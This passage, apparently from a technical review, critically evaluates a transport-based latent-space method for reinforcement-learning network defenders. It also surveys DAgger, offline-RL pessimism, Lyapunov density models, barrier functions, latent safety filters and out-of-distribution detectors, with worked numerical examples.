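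Spreading the embeddings evenly also pushes rare states closer together. Suppose one cluster of width 0.2 holds 99% of the training states and another of the same width holds 1%. After spreading, the common cluster takes up 0.99 of the interval and the rare one 0.01. Two embeddings that were 0.1 apart end up 0.495 apart in the common cluster and 0.005 apart in the rare one. If the scripted attackers seldom reach the operational subnet, the states where they do will occupy little of the cube, which will make them harder for the policy to distinguish. Distances change less in more dimensions, because the cluster can shrink a little in each direction.

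All of this describes an exact map, which the learned network $h_\psi$ only approximates. Between or beyond the training codes, its output depends on how the network extrapolates. The paper doesn't specify the network's last layer. If that layer limits every coordinate to between 0 and 1, every embedding lands in the cube. Otherwise, some unfamiliar embeddings may fall outside, where a distance check could still find them. To judge how unfamiliar a state is, a builder should measure the distance both before and after the transport stage.

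### The experiments

Ramamurthy and Dhir train their defenders on networks from a scenario generator. It picks the number of subnets and hosts at random within set limits, labels each subnet as user, enterprise or operational, and sets where the attacker, the defender and the users start. Each training network has either the B-line or the Meander attacker. Because a defender can lose three times as many points on a network with three operational servers as on one with a single server, they rescale all rewards to the range of CAGE Challenge 2.

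They trained each variant on sets of 4 to 1,024 topologies. The scores are averages over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps for sets of up to 128 topologies, and over 50 episodes for larger sets.

| Topologies | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −36 | −45 | −34 |
| 8 | −31 | −54 | −33 |
| 16 | −58 | −56 | −53 |
| 32 | −79 | −98 | −54 |
| 64 | −394 | −36 | −29 |
| 128 | −431 | −59 | −48 |
| 256 | −813 | −121 | −132 |
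| 512 | −779 | −117 | −118 |
| 1,024 | −876 | −238 | −178 |

They call M2 and M3 comparable to the Cardiff defender up to 128 topologies. That is generous, because Cardiff scores −13 and −16 against the two attackers on the original network. However, a single policy for 128 networks has a much harder task. The scores also don't fall steadily as the number of topologies grows. M3 did better on 64 topologies than on 4, so which networks were drawn, or luck in training, must matter a good deal.

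In another experiment they trained M1 and M2 on 32 topologies with different encoder layers and tested them on 50 randomly drawn topologies. Two layers always scored better than one. M1 scored between −215 and −62 depending on the type and number of layers, while M2 scored −32 with one layer and −18 with two. The −18 is hard to reconcile with the table above, where M2 scored −98 after training on 32 topologies. The two experiments have the same design, yet the gap between these scores is larger than most of the differences between M2 and M3.

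On a network of 1,000 hosts, divided into ten subnets of 100, M3 scored −2.4 against Meander and −51 against B-line. These scores mainly reflect how slowly the attackers advance. Ramamurthy and Dhir note that it is difficult to design a good attacker for a network this size, and that B-line disrupted the operational server only 23 times in 50 episodes. Without the score of a defender that does nothing, nobody can tell how much M3 contributed.

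In the paper's clearest test of unfamiliar behaviour, M2 faced an attacker it had not trained against. It scored −16 against B-line after training only against Meander, and −21 against Meander after training only against B-line. Both results are good, but the paper doesn't give the same two defenders' scores against the attackers they trained with, so we can't tell how much the switch affected their scores.

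**Message-passing defenders.** M3 was also compared with seven of Nyberg and Johnson's message-passing defenders, each trained on a network of a single size from 10 to 16 hosts. M3 averaged −16.7 over the seven sizes, and the others averaged between −55 and −76. But M3 had trained on all seven test networks, after pre-training on 256 others, and for 2 million steps instead of 0.8 million. Each message-passing defender did much better on the size it had trained on, and their average was −27.0 on those sizes and −71.1 on the other six. M3 still beat the defender trained on each size by between 2 and 20 points, so it has a real advantage on networks that both had trained on. It is still unknown how M3 would do at a size absent from its training.

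Shuffling the host list reduced Cardiff's score from −13 to −699 against B-line and from −16 to −521 against Meander. M3 scored −42 against B-line and −20 against Meander, with or without the shuffle. The shuffle also had no effect on any of the seven message-passing defenders, or on the local and attention versions that King and colleagues tested. None of these other defenders has a transport stage, so transport isn't needed to explain why the shuffle didn't affect M3.

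M1 trained on eight topologies. Halfway through each of 1,000 test episodes, the network switched from the original factory layout to one of those eight. The table shows the average reward at individual steps. It includes a message-passing defender trained on 13 hosts, the PPO defender trained on the original network, and a second PPO defender that was trained on the new network and takes over after the switch.

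| Step | M1 | Message passing | PPO, original network | PPO, new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.63 | −0.81 | −1.03 | |
| 50 | −0.71 | −0.92 | −0.47 | |
| 75 | −1.31 | −0.88 | −2.78 | −1.03 |
| 100 | −1.20 | −1.07 | −2.84 | −0.59 |

Ramamurthy and Dhir write that M1 adapts seamlessly to the new topology, but its penalty per step nearly doubled between steps 50 and 75, from 0.71 to 1.31. It still clearly copes better than the PPO defender trained on the original network, which becomes almost useless. The message-passing defender, which has no transport stage, did worse than M1 before the switch but better at both later steps, and its penalty hardly changed. M1 had also trained on the new topology, so the experiment doesn't test the scenario in Ramamurthy and Dhir's argument, where an action leads to an unfamiliar state.

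### How much of this is due to transport

Only one experiment is meant to measure the contribution of transport. On 64 topologies, with both attackers, M3 scored −28.8 and a message-passing defender scored −69.2. Ramamurthy and Dhir reason that their model without the transport stage is a message-passing network, so the 40-point difference is due to that stage.

The two defenders differ in many other ways. M3 has a graph transformer and an encoder pretrained to reconstruct graphs. It trained on the 64 test topologies against both attackers for 2 million steps. The other defender trained on one 13-host network against only Meander for 0.8 million steps. Nyberg and Johnson had also removed the decoys from its actions. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

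The scores of M1 on the same 64 topologies make it hard to give transport the credit. M1 uses the same two transport losses as M2, and it had trained on those topologies, yet it scored −394. The message-passing defender, without any transport and trained on one network, lost less than a fifth as many points. M2 differs from M1 in its encoder and scored −36, so the graph transformer evidently made most of the difference there. (Scores as low as M1's may include the 1,500-point penalty for actions that make the simulation fail. The paper doesn't break them down.)

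Ramamurthy and Dhir attribute M3's lead mainly to the separate training of its encoder. They explain that training everything together, as in M2, prioritises the reward and leaves the latent space imperfect. In M3, the encoder first organises the topologies, and the policy then learns what to do in each. They also conclude that the method is on par with graph-based defenders that don't use transport and is more adaptable, and report that it needed 3 to 10 times as much training as other leading defenders.

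The best case for the method rests on M3. If the reward crowds out the transport losses in joint training, then M1 and M2 did not test transport fairly. In M3, those losses shape the latent space before training uses any reward, and M3 has the best score at six of the nine numbers of topologies. One policy handles 64 networks at about 29 points per episode, and networks of seven sizes at about 17. An evenly filled cube could also help a policy because neural networks tend to learn more easily from inputs with a limited and uniform range. M1's failure is compatible with this case, since it shows that transport losses are not sufficient but leaves open whether they improve an encoder that is already good.

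### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A fair test would keep M3's graph transformer, topologies, attackers, actions and number of training steps, and change only the use of transport. Four versions would distinguish between the possible explanations.

| Version | Losses in pre-training | Stage between encoder and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | AE + FGW + MSE | $h_\psi$ |
| No transport | AE | None |
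| Extra layers only | AE | A network of the same size as $h_\psi$, trained on the reward |
| Even spread only | AE | Each coordinate replaced by its percentile among the training embeddings |

If the full method beats the version without a stage but not the others, the gain may come from having more layers. If the percentile version does as well as the full method, a convenient range of inputs is enough without the transport calculation. Repeating all four versions with an encoder trained together with the policy would show how much the separate pre-training contributes.

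Each version needs many training runs. If the average score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the measured difference between two versions with five runs each has a standard error of 9.5 points, about as large as a real difference of 10 points. Twenty runs each would reduce the standard error to 4.7.

The test episodes should include topologies and attackers left out of training, and mid-episode changes that no training episode contained, such as the isolation of a whole subnet. For every test state, the tester should record the distance to the nearest training state before and after the transport stage, each time divided by the typical distance between neighbouring training states. Some states will be far from the training states before the stage and close to them after it. Restarting the simulator from those states and trying each plausible first action, as in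 the procedure for finding merged states, shows whether the policy chose well. If the full method chooses worse actions in these states than the version without transport, the stage is making unfamiliar states look familiar to the policy when they should be treated differently, whereas better choices mean that moving the states into the known region was useful.

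## Training on more states, or avoiding those not covered

A transport stage can move the embedding of a new state closer to familiar ones, but it doesn't teach the policy what to do in that state. Training the defender on more states can. The alternative is to restrict the defender's actions so that the network stays in states that training covered. Researchers developed most methods for this on robots without an opponent, so a network defender, which faces an attacker, has to meet a stricter condition.

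### Generated topologies and varied attackers

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings between training episodes, in the hope that the live network will fall within the range covered in training. For topologies, the simplest method connects each pair of hosts with a fixed probability. Ramamurthy and Dhir note that $N$ hosts allow $2^{N(N-1)/2}$ undirected networks. Going from 13 hosts to 14 multiplies this number by $2^{13}$, or 8,192, and 20 hosts allow about $10^{57}$ networks.

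Rules like those in their scenario generator greatly slow this growth. If a generator divides interchangeable hosts among a user, an enterprise and an operational subnet, leaving none empty, there are 66 possible divisions for 13 hosts and 4,851 for 100. If the links between subnets can also vary, the number of possible networks again grows rapidly, this time with the number of subnets. Ten subnets allow about 35 trillion link patterns. The rules also leave gaps in training. If every generated network keeps user machines away from the operational subnet, the defender never trains on the temporary link that an administrator sets up between them.

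Generating starting networks also doesn't cover changes later in an episode. If no action in the simulator can isolate a subnet, the defender will never train on a subnet that has just been cut off during an attack, however many topologies the builder generates. The builder also has to add that action to the simulator.

Training on more variety can lower performance on any one network or against any one attacker. In McFadden and colleagues' experiment, for example, the defender trained against both scripted attackers lost about twice as many points against B-line as one trained only against B-line.

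Such a gap can have several causes. Each attacker or topology gets a smaller share of the training steps, which longer training can fix. The neural network may be too small for all the tasks, in which case a larger one should help. The policy may also be unable to distinguish between attackers, so it has to choose actions that are acceptable against all of them. In that case, longer training or a larger network won't help unless the defender also gets more information, such as a longer history of observations.

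Training against varied attackers also protects a policy only against attacks that resemble the ones it trained on. The Go programs that trained on a known attack still lost to newly trained adversaries.

### Correcting the defender's own failures

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects training data in the states that a policy's own mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed it as a remedy for compounding errors. It requires an expert that can name the right action in any state.

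1. The policy learns from the expert's demonstrations.
2. The policy runs in the simulator, which records the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert may choose some of the actions.
3. The expert names the action it would have taken in each recorded state.
4. The builder adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy, and returns to step 2.

DAgger lowers the error rate in states that the policy itself visits, as the bound with an extra cost of $uT\varepsilon$ requires.

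For a network defender, the expert could be a planner that is too slow for live use, such as the tree search by Hammar, Dhir and Stadler. At 30 seconds per action, labelling 10,000 states would take 83 hours on one machine, or less if the work were split across several machines.

The expert should have the same information as the defender. Suppose an expert who sees the full simulator state recommends Remove for user access and Restore for root access, but the defender's observations are identical in the two cases. If the two cases are equally common, the policy learns to choose each action half the time. It then picks Remove for half of the root compromises, where Remove fails.

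In *Failing Forward*, Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on robots. They started with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They ran the model, collected its failures, and used a motion planner to work out corrected movements. They then trained the model on these corrections together with the original successful demonstrations. Unlike DAgger, the method doesn't require an expert to label every state the policy visits.

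They also trained a second component on the raw failures and used it to steer the robot away from similar movements. The table shows success rates over 75 simulated attempts per task, with objects or scenes that differed from those in training.

| Task | Successful demonstrations only | With corrected failures | With corrected failures and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cylinder upright | 14.7% | 53.3% | 62.7% |
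| Stack cubes in a cluttered scene | 16.0% | 41.3% | 48.0% |
| Put a lemon and a strawberry in a bowl | 10.7% | 54.7% | 64.0% |

Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the model with corrected failures also had more training data, and the comparison doesn't include a model given the same number of extra ordinary demonstrations, so some of the improvement may come from the amount of data. On one long task with familiar objects, corrections alone raised success from 38.6% to 45.3%, steering alone raised it to 50.7%, and both together raised it to 56.7%. On that task, examples of what to avoid therefore helped at least as much as examples of how to recover.

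Someone building a network defence policy can apply the same idea by restarting the simulator shortly before the attacker disrupts the operational server, searching for a better sequence of actions, and adding it to the training data. This gives the defender practice at returning to known states. It can't teach recovery from every failure, because no defensive action can recover stolen data the way a robot can pick up a dropped can.

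### Penalties for unfamiliar states

A builder can train the policy to avoid states that the data don't cover, instead of training it on more states. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this pessimism. The learner builds a world model from a fixed log and lowers the reward wherever the model might be wrong.

*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and colleagues, divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown ones. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, the practical version trains several world models $f_1, f_2, \dots$ on the same log and calls a combination unknown if their predictions differ too much:

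$$\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert>\text{threshold}.$$

Training then uses the altered reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}r(s,a) & \text{if known}\\ -\kappa & \text{if unknown,}\end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a large penalty. An unknown combination also leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the simulated episode can't leave.

MOPO, another method from 2020, has no sharp boundary. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts its negative bonuses with MOReL's division into known and unknown. With $u(s,a)$ as the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ as its weight, the reward becomes

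$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Suppose the models predict a reward of −1.2 for restoring a server, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and −0.5 for blocking a subnet, with an uncertainty of 2. MOPO with $\lambda=1$ gives restoring a score of −1.3 and blocking −2.5, so restoring ranks higher. With $\lambda=0.2$, the scores are −1.22 and −0.9, so blocking ranks higher. If the uncertainty measures how much the models disagree, MOReL with a threshold of 1 treats blocking as unknown regardless of its predicted reward.

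Neither penalty takes the attacker's action as input. If the attacker in the log did nothing after a certain defensive action, all the models will confidently predict that nothing happens, even though a new attacker may do something else. Pessimism therefore protects much better against unfamiliar actions by the defender than against unfamiliar actions by the attacker. If the models all take the same embedding as input, their predictions for merged states also agree, even when they are all wrong.

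### Lyapunov density models

An action can be common in the training data and still lead to a state where every further action is rare. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, developed a measure that takes these later steps into account. Let $P(s,a)$ be the density of the training data, which says how common a state and action are. Their measure is

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

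The maximum finds the least familiar moment of a future sequence, and the minimum picks the sequence in which that moment is most familiar. A program can compute $G$ by starting with $-\log P$ and repeatedly applying

$$G(s,a)\leftarrow\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. If the controller takes only actions with $G(s,a)\le-\log c$, it can always find another such action in the next state. The system then never has to enter a combination with a density below $c$. A set of states that a controller can stay in forever is called control-invariant.

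One of their examples has states numbered along a line. The agent starts at 0 and earns a reward for moving right. With a planning horizon of three steps, the data contain moves right from 0, 1 and 2, moves left from 0, −1 and −2, and staying still at −3, each with probability 1/8. The remaining 1/8 is spread over many actions at state 3. If there are 100, each has probability 1/800.

A planner that looks three steps ahead and requires a density of at least 1/8 moves right, because all three moves satisfy the limit. The data contain no moves to the left after the first move, so the planner can't turn back and reaches state 3, where every action is rare. $G$ is $\log 800$ (about 6.7) for moving right from state 0 and $\log 8$ (about 2.1) for moving left. The same limit applied to $G$ therefore allows only the move to the left, which leads to a state where the agent can stay.

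How the training data was collected also matters. For a system that spirals outwards by itself, Kang and colleagues found that data from random actions gave only a tiny invariant set at high density, while data from a noisy controller that steadied the system gave a much larger one. A log from a competent defender that regularly brings the network back under control should likewise be more useful than a log of random actions for keeping the network in states the data covers.

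Planners restricted by $G$ performed best in tests on each of three tasks, which were a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and blood glucose control. Planners with a simple density limit or a limit on model disagreement came next, and unrestricted ones rarely succeeded. The hopper fell over if the threshold was too loose, and if it was too strict, the hopper stood still, which kept it in familiar states without completing the task.

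The guarantee assumes that $f$ is deterministic and that $G$ is correct. Learning with a discount factor weakens the guarantee over time. Even without any other error, the guaranteed density after $t$ steps is $c^{\,\gamma^{-t}}$. With $c=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this falls to about 0.0000034 after 100 steps.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function $B$ is positive inside a safe region, negative outside and zero on the boundary. A filter lets the normal controller act as long as $B$ doesn't fall too fast. In the simplest version, the condition is

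$$\dot B(x,u)\ge-\eta B(x),$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ in state $x$ under action $u$, and $\eta$ is a positive constant. With $\eta=2$, $B$ may fall by 1 per second where it equals 0.5, but only by 0.2 per second where it equals 0.1. At the boundary it may not fall at all. If the proposed action violates the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

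Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (*In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, 2023) learn $B$ in a latent space from demonstrations that contain only safe behaviour. Training also needs examples of states to avoid, which they create using a model of the actions the demonstrator tends to choose. They pick actions that are unlikely under this model, predict one step ahead, and label the resulting states as outside the region.

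They tested the filter in two simulations, with camera images as input. In the first, a robot crosses a room around an obstacle, and in the second, a car drives through a corridor. The table gives the share of time the robot or car spent in collision (or, for the robot, outside the room). Intervention is the sum of the squared changes to the controller's commands.

| Filter | Robot: time in violation | Robot: intervention | Car: time in collision | Car: intervention |
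|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Limit on unlikely actions, best setting | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Limit on model disagreement, best setting | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The barrier function caused fewer collisions than the limit on unlikely actions and changed the commands less. Limiting disagreement at the next step hardly helped, which is a warning for anyone who plans to use it as the only safeguard. (The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the two limits, because they tried 200 random actions and let the original command through if none was acceptable.)

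Castañeda and colleagues point out that training checks the conditions only at individual data points, so the method doesn't guarantee that the system stays in the region.

A network defender's actions are separate commands, so "the closest action" has no obvious meaning. The filter could instead choose the policy's highest-ranked command that passes the check. The method for creating bad examples is also risky, because if the demonstrator rarely isolated a subnet, training would label the states after isolation as ones to avoid, even where isolation was the right response.

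### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter uses a world model to work out whether the system can still avoid failure. Its safety value, leaving out the discount factor, is

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

where $z$ is the current embedding, $z'$ the predicted next one, and $\ell(z)$ is negative if $z$ represents a failure. $V$ is therefore the worst value of $\ell$ along the safest available path. If a proposed action would make $V$ fall to about zero or below, the filter replaces it with the safest action it can find.

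The world model itself can be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model for a simulated car, trained on data that never included driving into a certain forbidden area. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove there, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. The predicted embedding looked normal, so checking its distance from training embeddings would have missed the error.

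They therefore measure how much several models disagree about a transition, and subtract the part that comes from ordinary randomness. If this uncertainty is $u$, the filter uses

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\ w(\epsilon-u)\},$$

with a threshold $\epsilon$ and a positive weight $w$. Suppose the model predicts a safe state with $\ell=0.8$, but $u=0.5$, $\epsilon=0.3$ and $w=2$. Then $\tilde\ell=-0.4$, and the filter treats the transition as a failure. Because this value enters the calculation of $V$, the filter also avoids actions that lead to such transitions several steps later. Seo and colleagues tested it on three camera-based tasks in simulation and on hardware, including a robot arm that a person controlled in the block-stacking game Jenga. They report that it detected risks early and proposed safe actions within the training distribution.

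*When World Models Lie* (2026) measures prediction errors during operation by comparing each predicted embedding with the one the encoder computes from the next observation. It uses these errors to build a set of plausible embeddings, then takes the lowest safety value in that set. This could help against a new attacker, because unexpected attacks would increase the errors even if all the models' predictions agreed beforehand. But the filter becomes more cautious only after the attack has had a visible effect, and a busy period among users could also make it more cautious.

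Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, link a filter's caution to the merging of different states. They group similar embeddings and actions into cells, and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. They prove that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to avoid accepting any dangerous transition in the data. Suppose a log contains 900 safe and 100 dangerous transitions, and the cells containing both kinds hold 180 of the safe ones and 10 of the dangerous ones. The filter must then refuse 20% of the safe transitions to block every dangerous one. If it accepts the mixed cells instead, it lets through 10% of the dangerous transitions.

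They compared three designs on a navigation task: a safety classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. With the same limit on missed dangers, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap, refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. A network builder could keep the policy's encoder unchanged and train a second one for the filter. The second encoder can recover information that the first drops, but not information missing from the observation.

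The theorem behind their filter bounds the probability of leaving the recoverable states in one step. With a bound of 1% per step, the chance of leaving within 100 steps could still reach 63%, as in the earlier example. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that dangerous transitions resemble those used for calibration, and an adaptive attacker can violate both assumptions.

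### The condition for a network with an attacker

On a network, an attacker's or user's move follows the defender's action. The defender can stay in a set $K$ of known states only if, for every state $s$ in $K$, it has an action $a$ such that

$$f(s,a,b,g)\in K\quad\text{for every attacker move } b \text{ and user move } g.$$

The defender has to pick $a$ before it knows $b$ and $g$, so the same action must work against every possible $b$ and $g$. Ramamurthy and Dhir's favourable diagram shows only one sequence of moves, so it can't establish that any action does this.

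The following network has four states. In Clean, the attacker has no access. In Foothold, the attacker controls a user machine, and in Server, it also controls an enterprise server. In Cut off, the enterprise subnet is isolated. Training covered the first three states but not Cut off.

| State | Defender's action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Monitor | Clean, Foothold |
| Foothold | Monitor | Foothold, Server |
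| Foothold | Restore the user machine | Clean, Foothold |
| Server | Restore the server | Foothold, Server |

All the next states are known, so the set of Clean, Foothold and Server satisfies the condition. The attacker then gains one new move, which is to rewrite the firewall rules from a compromised server and isolate the subnet, even while a restoration is still running. Restoring the server can now also lead to Cut off, and no other action prevents this.

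The procedure removes every state without a suitable action, then checks the others again, because some of their actions may have relied on a removed state. It removes Server first but keeps Foothold, because restoring the user machine there leads only to Clean or Foothold. The remaining set, Clean and Foothold, satisfies the condition, but Monitor is no longer acceptable in Foothold because it can lead to Server. A defender that checked only whether training had covered the next state would still allow Monitor, because training included Server.

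This result depends on restoring the user machine in time. If the attacker can take the server during that restoration too, the defender has no suitable action in Foothold, so Foothold drops out. Clean then drops out as well, because the attacker can always move from Clean to Foothold. With this one additional attacker move, no starting point guarantees that the defender can stay in known states.

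The same reasoning gives a version of Kang and colleagues' measure for a network:

$$G(s,a)=\max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \max_{b,g}\min_{a'}G\big(f(s,a,b,g),a'\big)\Big\}.$$

The additional maximum assumes that the attacker and the users make the worst move. Calculating this exactly for $10^{39}$ states isn't feasible, so a builder would have to use a small abstract model or learn an approximation, which loses the proof. The calculation also includes only moves that somebody has listed, so it leaves out unknown exploits.

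Merged states make the condition stricter still, because one action then has to work for every state that shares the embedding.

If no set satisfies the condition, a builder can still calculate the probability of leaving. Suppose that in each step in Server, the attacker has a 5% chance of cutting off the subnet, and if the attacker fails, the restoration succeeds half the time. The chance that the subnet is cut off before the restoration succeeds is $0.05/(1-0.95\times0.5)$, or about 9.5%. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the defender would do in Cut off.

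The calculation also shows which state to add to the training data. The defender could train in Cut off and learn to reconnect the subnet, which leads back to Server, or to Cut off if the attacker isolates the subnet again. All four states would then be known and satisfy the condition. Training on this one state strengthens the guarantee more than training on thousands of topologies in which it never occurs.

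### Which defensive actions can be undone

Undoing an action is one way to return to a known state, but restoring the network's configuration may leave other effects in place.

| Action | What the defender can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor or Analyse | No change to the network | The attacker has had another turn |
| Set up a decoy | It can remove the decoy | The attacker may have learned to recognise it |
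| Isolate a host or subnet | It can reconnect it | Interrupted work |
| Remove or Restore | It can restart services | Lost evidence and, after Restore, any data without a backup |

Isolation is technically easy to reverse, but it often produces the states least familiar from training. Restore usually leads to a familiar state, but its side effects are harder to undo. A builder should therefore record separately whether an action can be undone and whether it leads to a familiar state.

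Moving between two states can also take longer in one direction than in the other. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025) use a learned distance that can differ between $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$. Their example is a cliff, which is easier to descend than to climb. Their planner moves between selected points in latent space, and a classifier keeps those points near the training data.

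A defender could use an asymmetric distance between states to estimate how many steps it would need to return after each action. If isolating a subnet takes one step and reconnecting it safely takes ten, a symmetric distance can't represent both. The estimate would still depend on the attackers in the training data, since a more capable attacker could make the return longer or impossible.

### When the familiar states include an intruder

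Castañeda and colleagues' demonstrations contain only safe behaviour, so staying close to them also means staying safe. The same is not true for a network defender, whose training data contain many attacks. In CAGE Challenge 2, the attacker has root access to User0 in every state, so a defender can stay in familiar states for the entire episode while the intruder remains in the network.

A strong penalty for unfamiliar states can make this worse. Suppose the attacker has root access on one more user machine and regains it after every restoration. Under the challenge's scoring, the defender loses 0.1 points for each step the attacker stays there, or 10 points over 100 steps. Isolating the user subnet would end the intrusion for a one-time loss of 3 points, but training never included isolation. With a MOReL penalty of 100, the policy leaves the attacker where it is. It avoids unfamiliar states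 by letting the intrusion continue, much as the hopper avoids them by standing still.

Seo and colleagues' filter distinguishes known failures from unfamiliar transitions, but it must still compare them when no good option is left. Suppose every familiar action leads to a disrupted operational server, with $\ell=-1$, and isolating the subnet has the earlier uncertainty of 0.5, with $\epsilon=0.3$. With $w=2$, isolation scores −0.4, so the filter isolates the subnet. With $w=10$, isolation scores −2, so the filter chooses a familiar action and the server is disrupted. The weight $w$ therefore determines how much known damage the defender will accept to avoid an uncertain outcome.

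If a penalty or filter keeps the defender to familiar actions, an attacker who knows this can choose intrusions that require an unfamiliar response. The builder should therefore let the defender practise isolation, reconnection and recovery in the simulator before adding any such restriction. The tests should include cases in which no familiar action removes the attacker, and compare the defender's losses with and without the restriction.

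## Detecting unfamiliar states and handing over control

Training can't include every state a network might enter, and restricting the defender's actions doesn't stop the attacker from causing unfamiliar ones. Builders therefore have to expect such states in live operation. A detector can score each state by how unfamiliar it is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The trained policy can then hand over control to a fallback, such as a fixed procedure or a human analyst.

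### Four kinds of detector

**Distance to the nearest training embeddings.** The detector stores the embeddings of many training states and scores the current embedding by its average distance to the $k$ closest ones. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the training embeddings are at 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. With $k=1$, a new embedding at 0.25 scores 0.05, and one at 0.5, in the gap, scores 0.3.

**Density models** estimate how common a region is in the training data. The Mahalanobis distance fits a single bell curve and measures how far a point lies from its centre, relative to the spread. In the example the centre is 0.5, so the point in the middle of the gap gets the best possible score, although no training state was near it. Kernel density estimation can avoid this by putting a small bell curve on every training point and adding them up, but the result depends on the width of the curves.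 With a width of 0.1, the estimated density at 0.5 is about a fiftieth of the density at 0.2. With a width of 0.5, the density is slightly higher at 0.5 than at 0.2, so the estimate no longer shows the gap.

**Disagreement within an ensemble.** Like MOReL, this detector compares several models' predictions of the next state. Each model is trained on a different random sample of the data, and the score is the variance of the predictions. If three models all predict that the attacker will hold 2 hosts, the score is 0. If they predict 1, 2 and 6 hosts, the score is 4.7.

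**Prediction error of a dynamics model.** The detector waits for the next state and compares it with the prediction. PEDM, a detector that Haider and colleagues proposed in 2023, draws several possible next states from each model in an ensemble and scores the smallest error:

$$z_t=\min_{m,k}\big\lVert s_{t+1}-\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}$ is sample $k$ from model $m$. Taking the smallest error allows for chance. If an exploit can either take a server or fail, some samples will show each outcome, and neither causes an alarm. If the attacker takes two servers at once and no sample shows that, the score is high.

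| Detector | What it reads | When it can score | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Usually the embedding, but any layer or the raw observation will do | As soon as the state arrives | States that share an embedding with training states |
| Density model | Embedding or raw observation | As soon as the state arrives | The same, and gaps that the fitted curve covers |
| Ensemble disagreement | Current state and a proposed action | Before the action | Cases where all the models make the same mistake |
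| Prediction error | The whole transition: state, action and next state | One step later | Unfamiliar states in which everything happens as predicted |

In network defence, a score based on prediction error can miss an unfamiliar state. For example, an intruder may control a server that no attacker controlled in training and do nothing for an hour. The state is unfamiliar, but because nothing changes, the predictions are correct and the score stays low.

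### Feature collapse

A detector that takes only the embedding as input can't tell apart states that share an embedding, whatever statistical method it uses. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes how a network can map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same embedding, which makes the model confident about both. The literature on uncertainty calls this feature collapse, and it is the silent failure in the earlier two-by-two table.

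Ordinary training encourages encoders to discard information that could reveal an unfamiliar state. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) notes that one strength of neural networks is that they ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. If a firewall rule never changed in training, the reward gives the encoder no training signal to represent it, and a detector on the embedding can't detect when an attacker rewrites the rule. *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the same limitation for density scores on graph encoders, the type that network defenders use.

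*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple check for whether unfamiliar inputs have collapsed onto familiar ones in the embedding space. The tester plots histograms of embedding density for familiar inputs and for deliberately unfamiliar ones. If the histograms don't overlap, none of the tested unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. Overlap is a warning of collapse but doesn't prove it, because two embeddings can lie in different places and have the same density. In the paper's example, constraining the feature space during training removed the overlap. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* cautions that such constraints may tune a neural network to the detection test without giving good uncertainty estimates near the training data. A defender needs good estimates there, because a single compromise on a large computer network moves the embedding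 very little.

A detector that reads the raw observation avoids collapse, but it reacts to every harmless novelty, such as an idle fourteenth machine. It also can't detect changes that no sensor records, such as decoys that have silently stopped working. A transition detector that predicts raw observations might still pick up that attacks on protected hosts now succeed, but if it predicts embeddings instead, the encoder may have removed the evidence.

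Training a classifier to recognise unfamiliar embeddings is also difficult because the training data contain only familiar states. Kobanda and colleagues create unfamiliar examples by mixing pairs of training states or extrapolating beyond them, then encoding the result. This is reasonable for positions in a maze, but a mixture of two network states can include a half-compromised host, which is impossible in a real network. The classifier might therefore learn to recognise impossible inputs instead of unfamiliar networks.

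### ATLAS: where the warning gets lost

Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026), in *ATLAS*, measured how much of the warning signal an encoder preserves. They used LeWM, a world model that encodes camera images as 192-number embeddings and plans by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal's embedding. For each of 200 episodes per task, they computed a nearest-neighbour score with $k=50$ against 1,500 training images, averaged it over the last three steps, and recorded whether the planner failed. They repeated this with features from several layers and with the simulator's true state.

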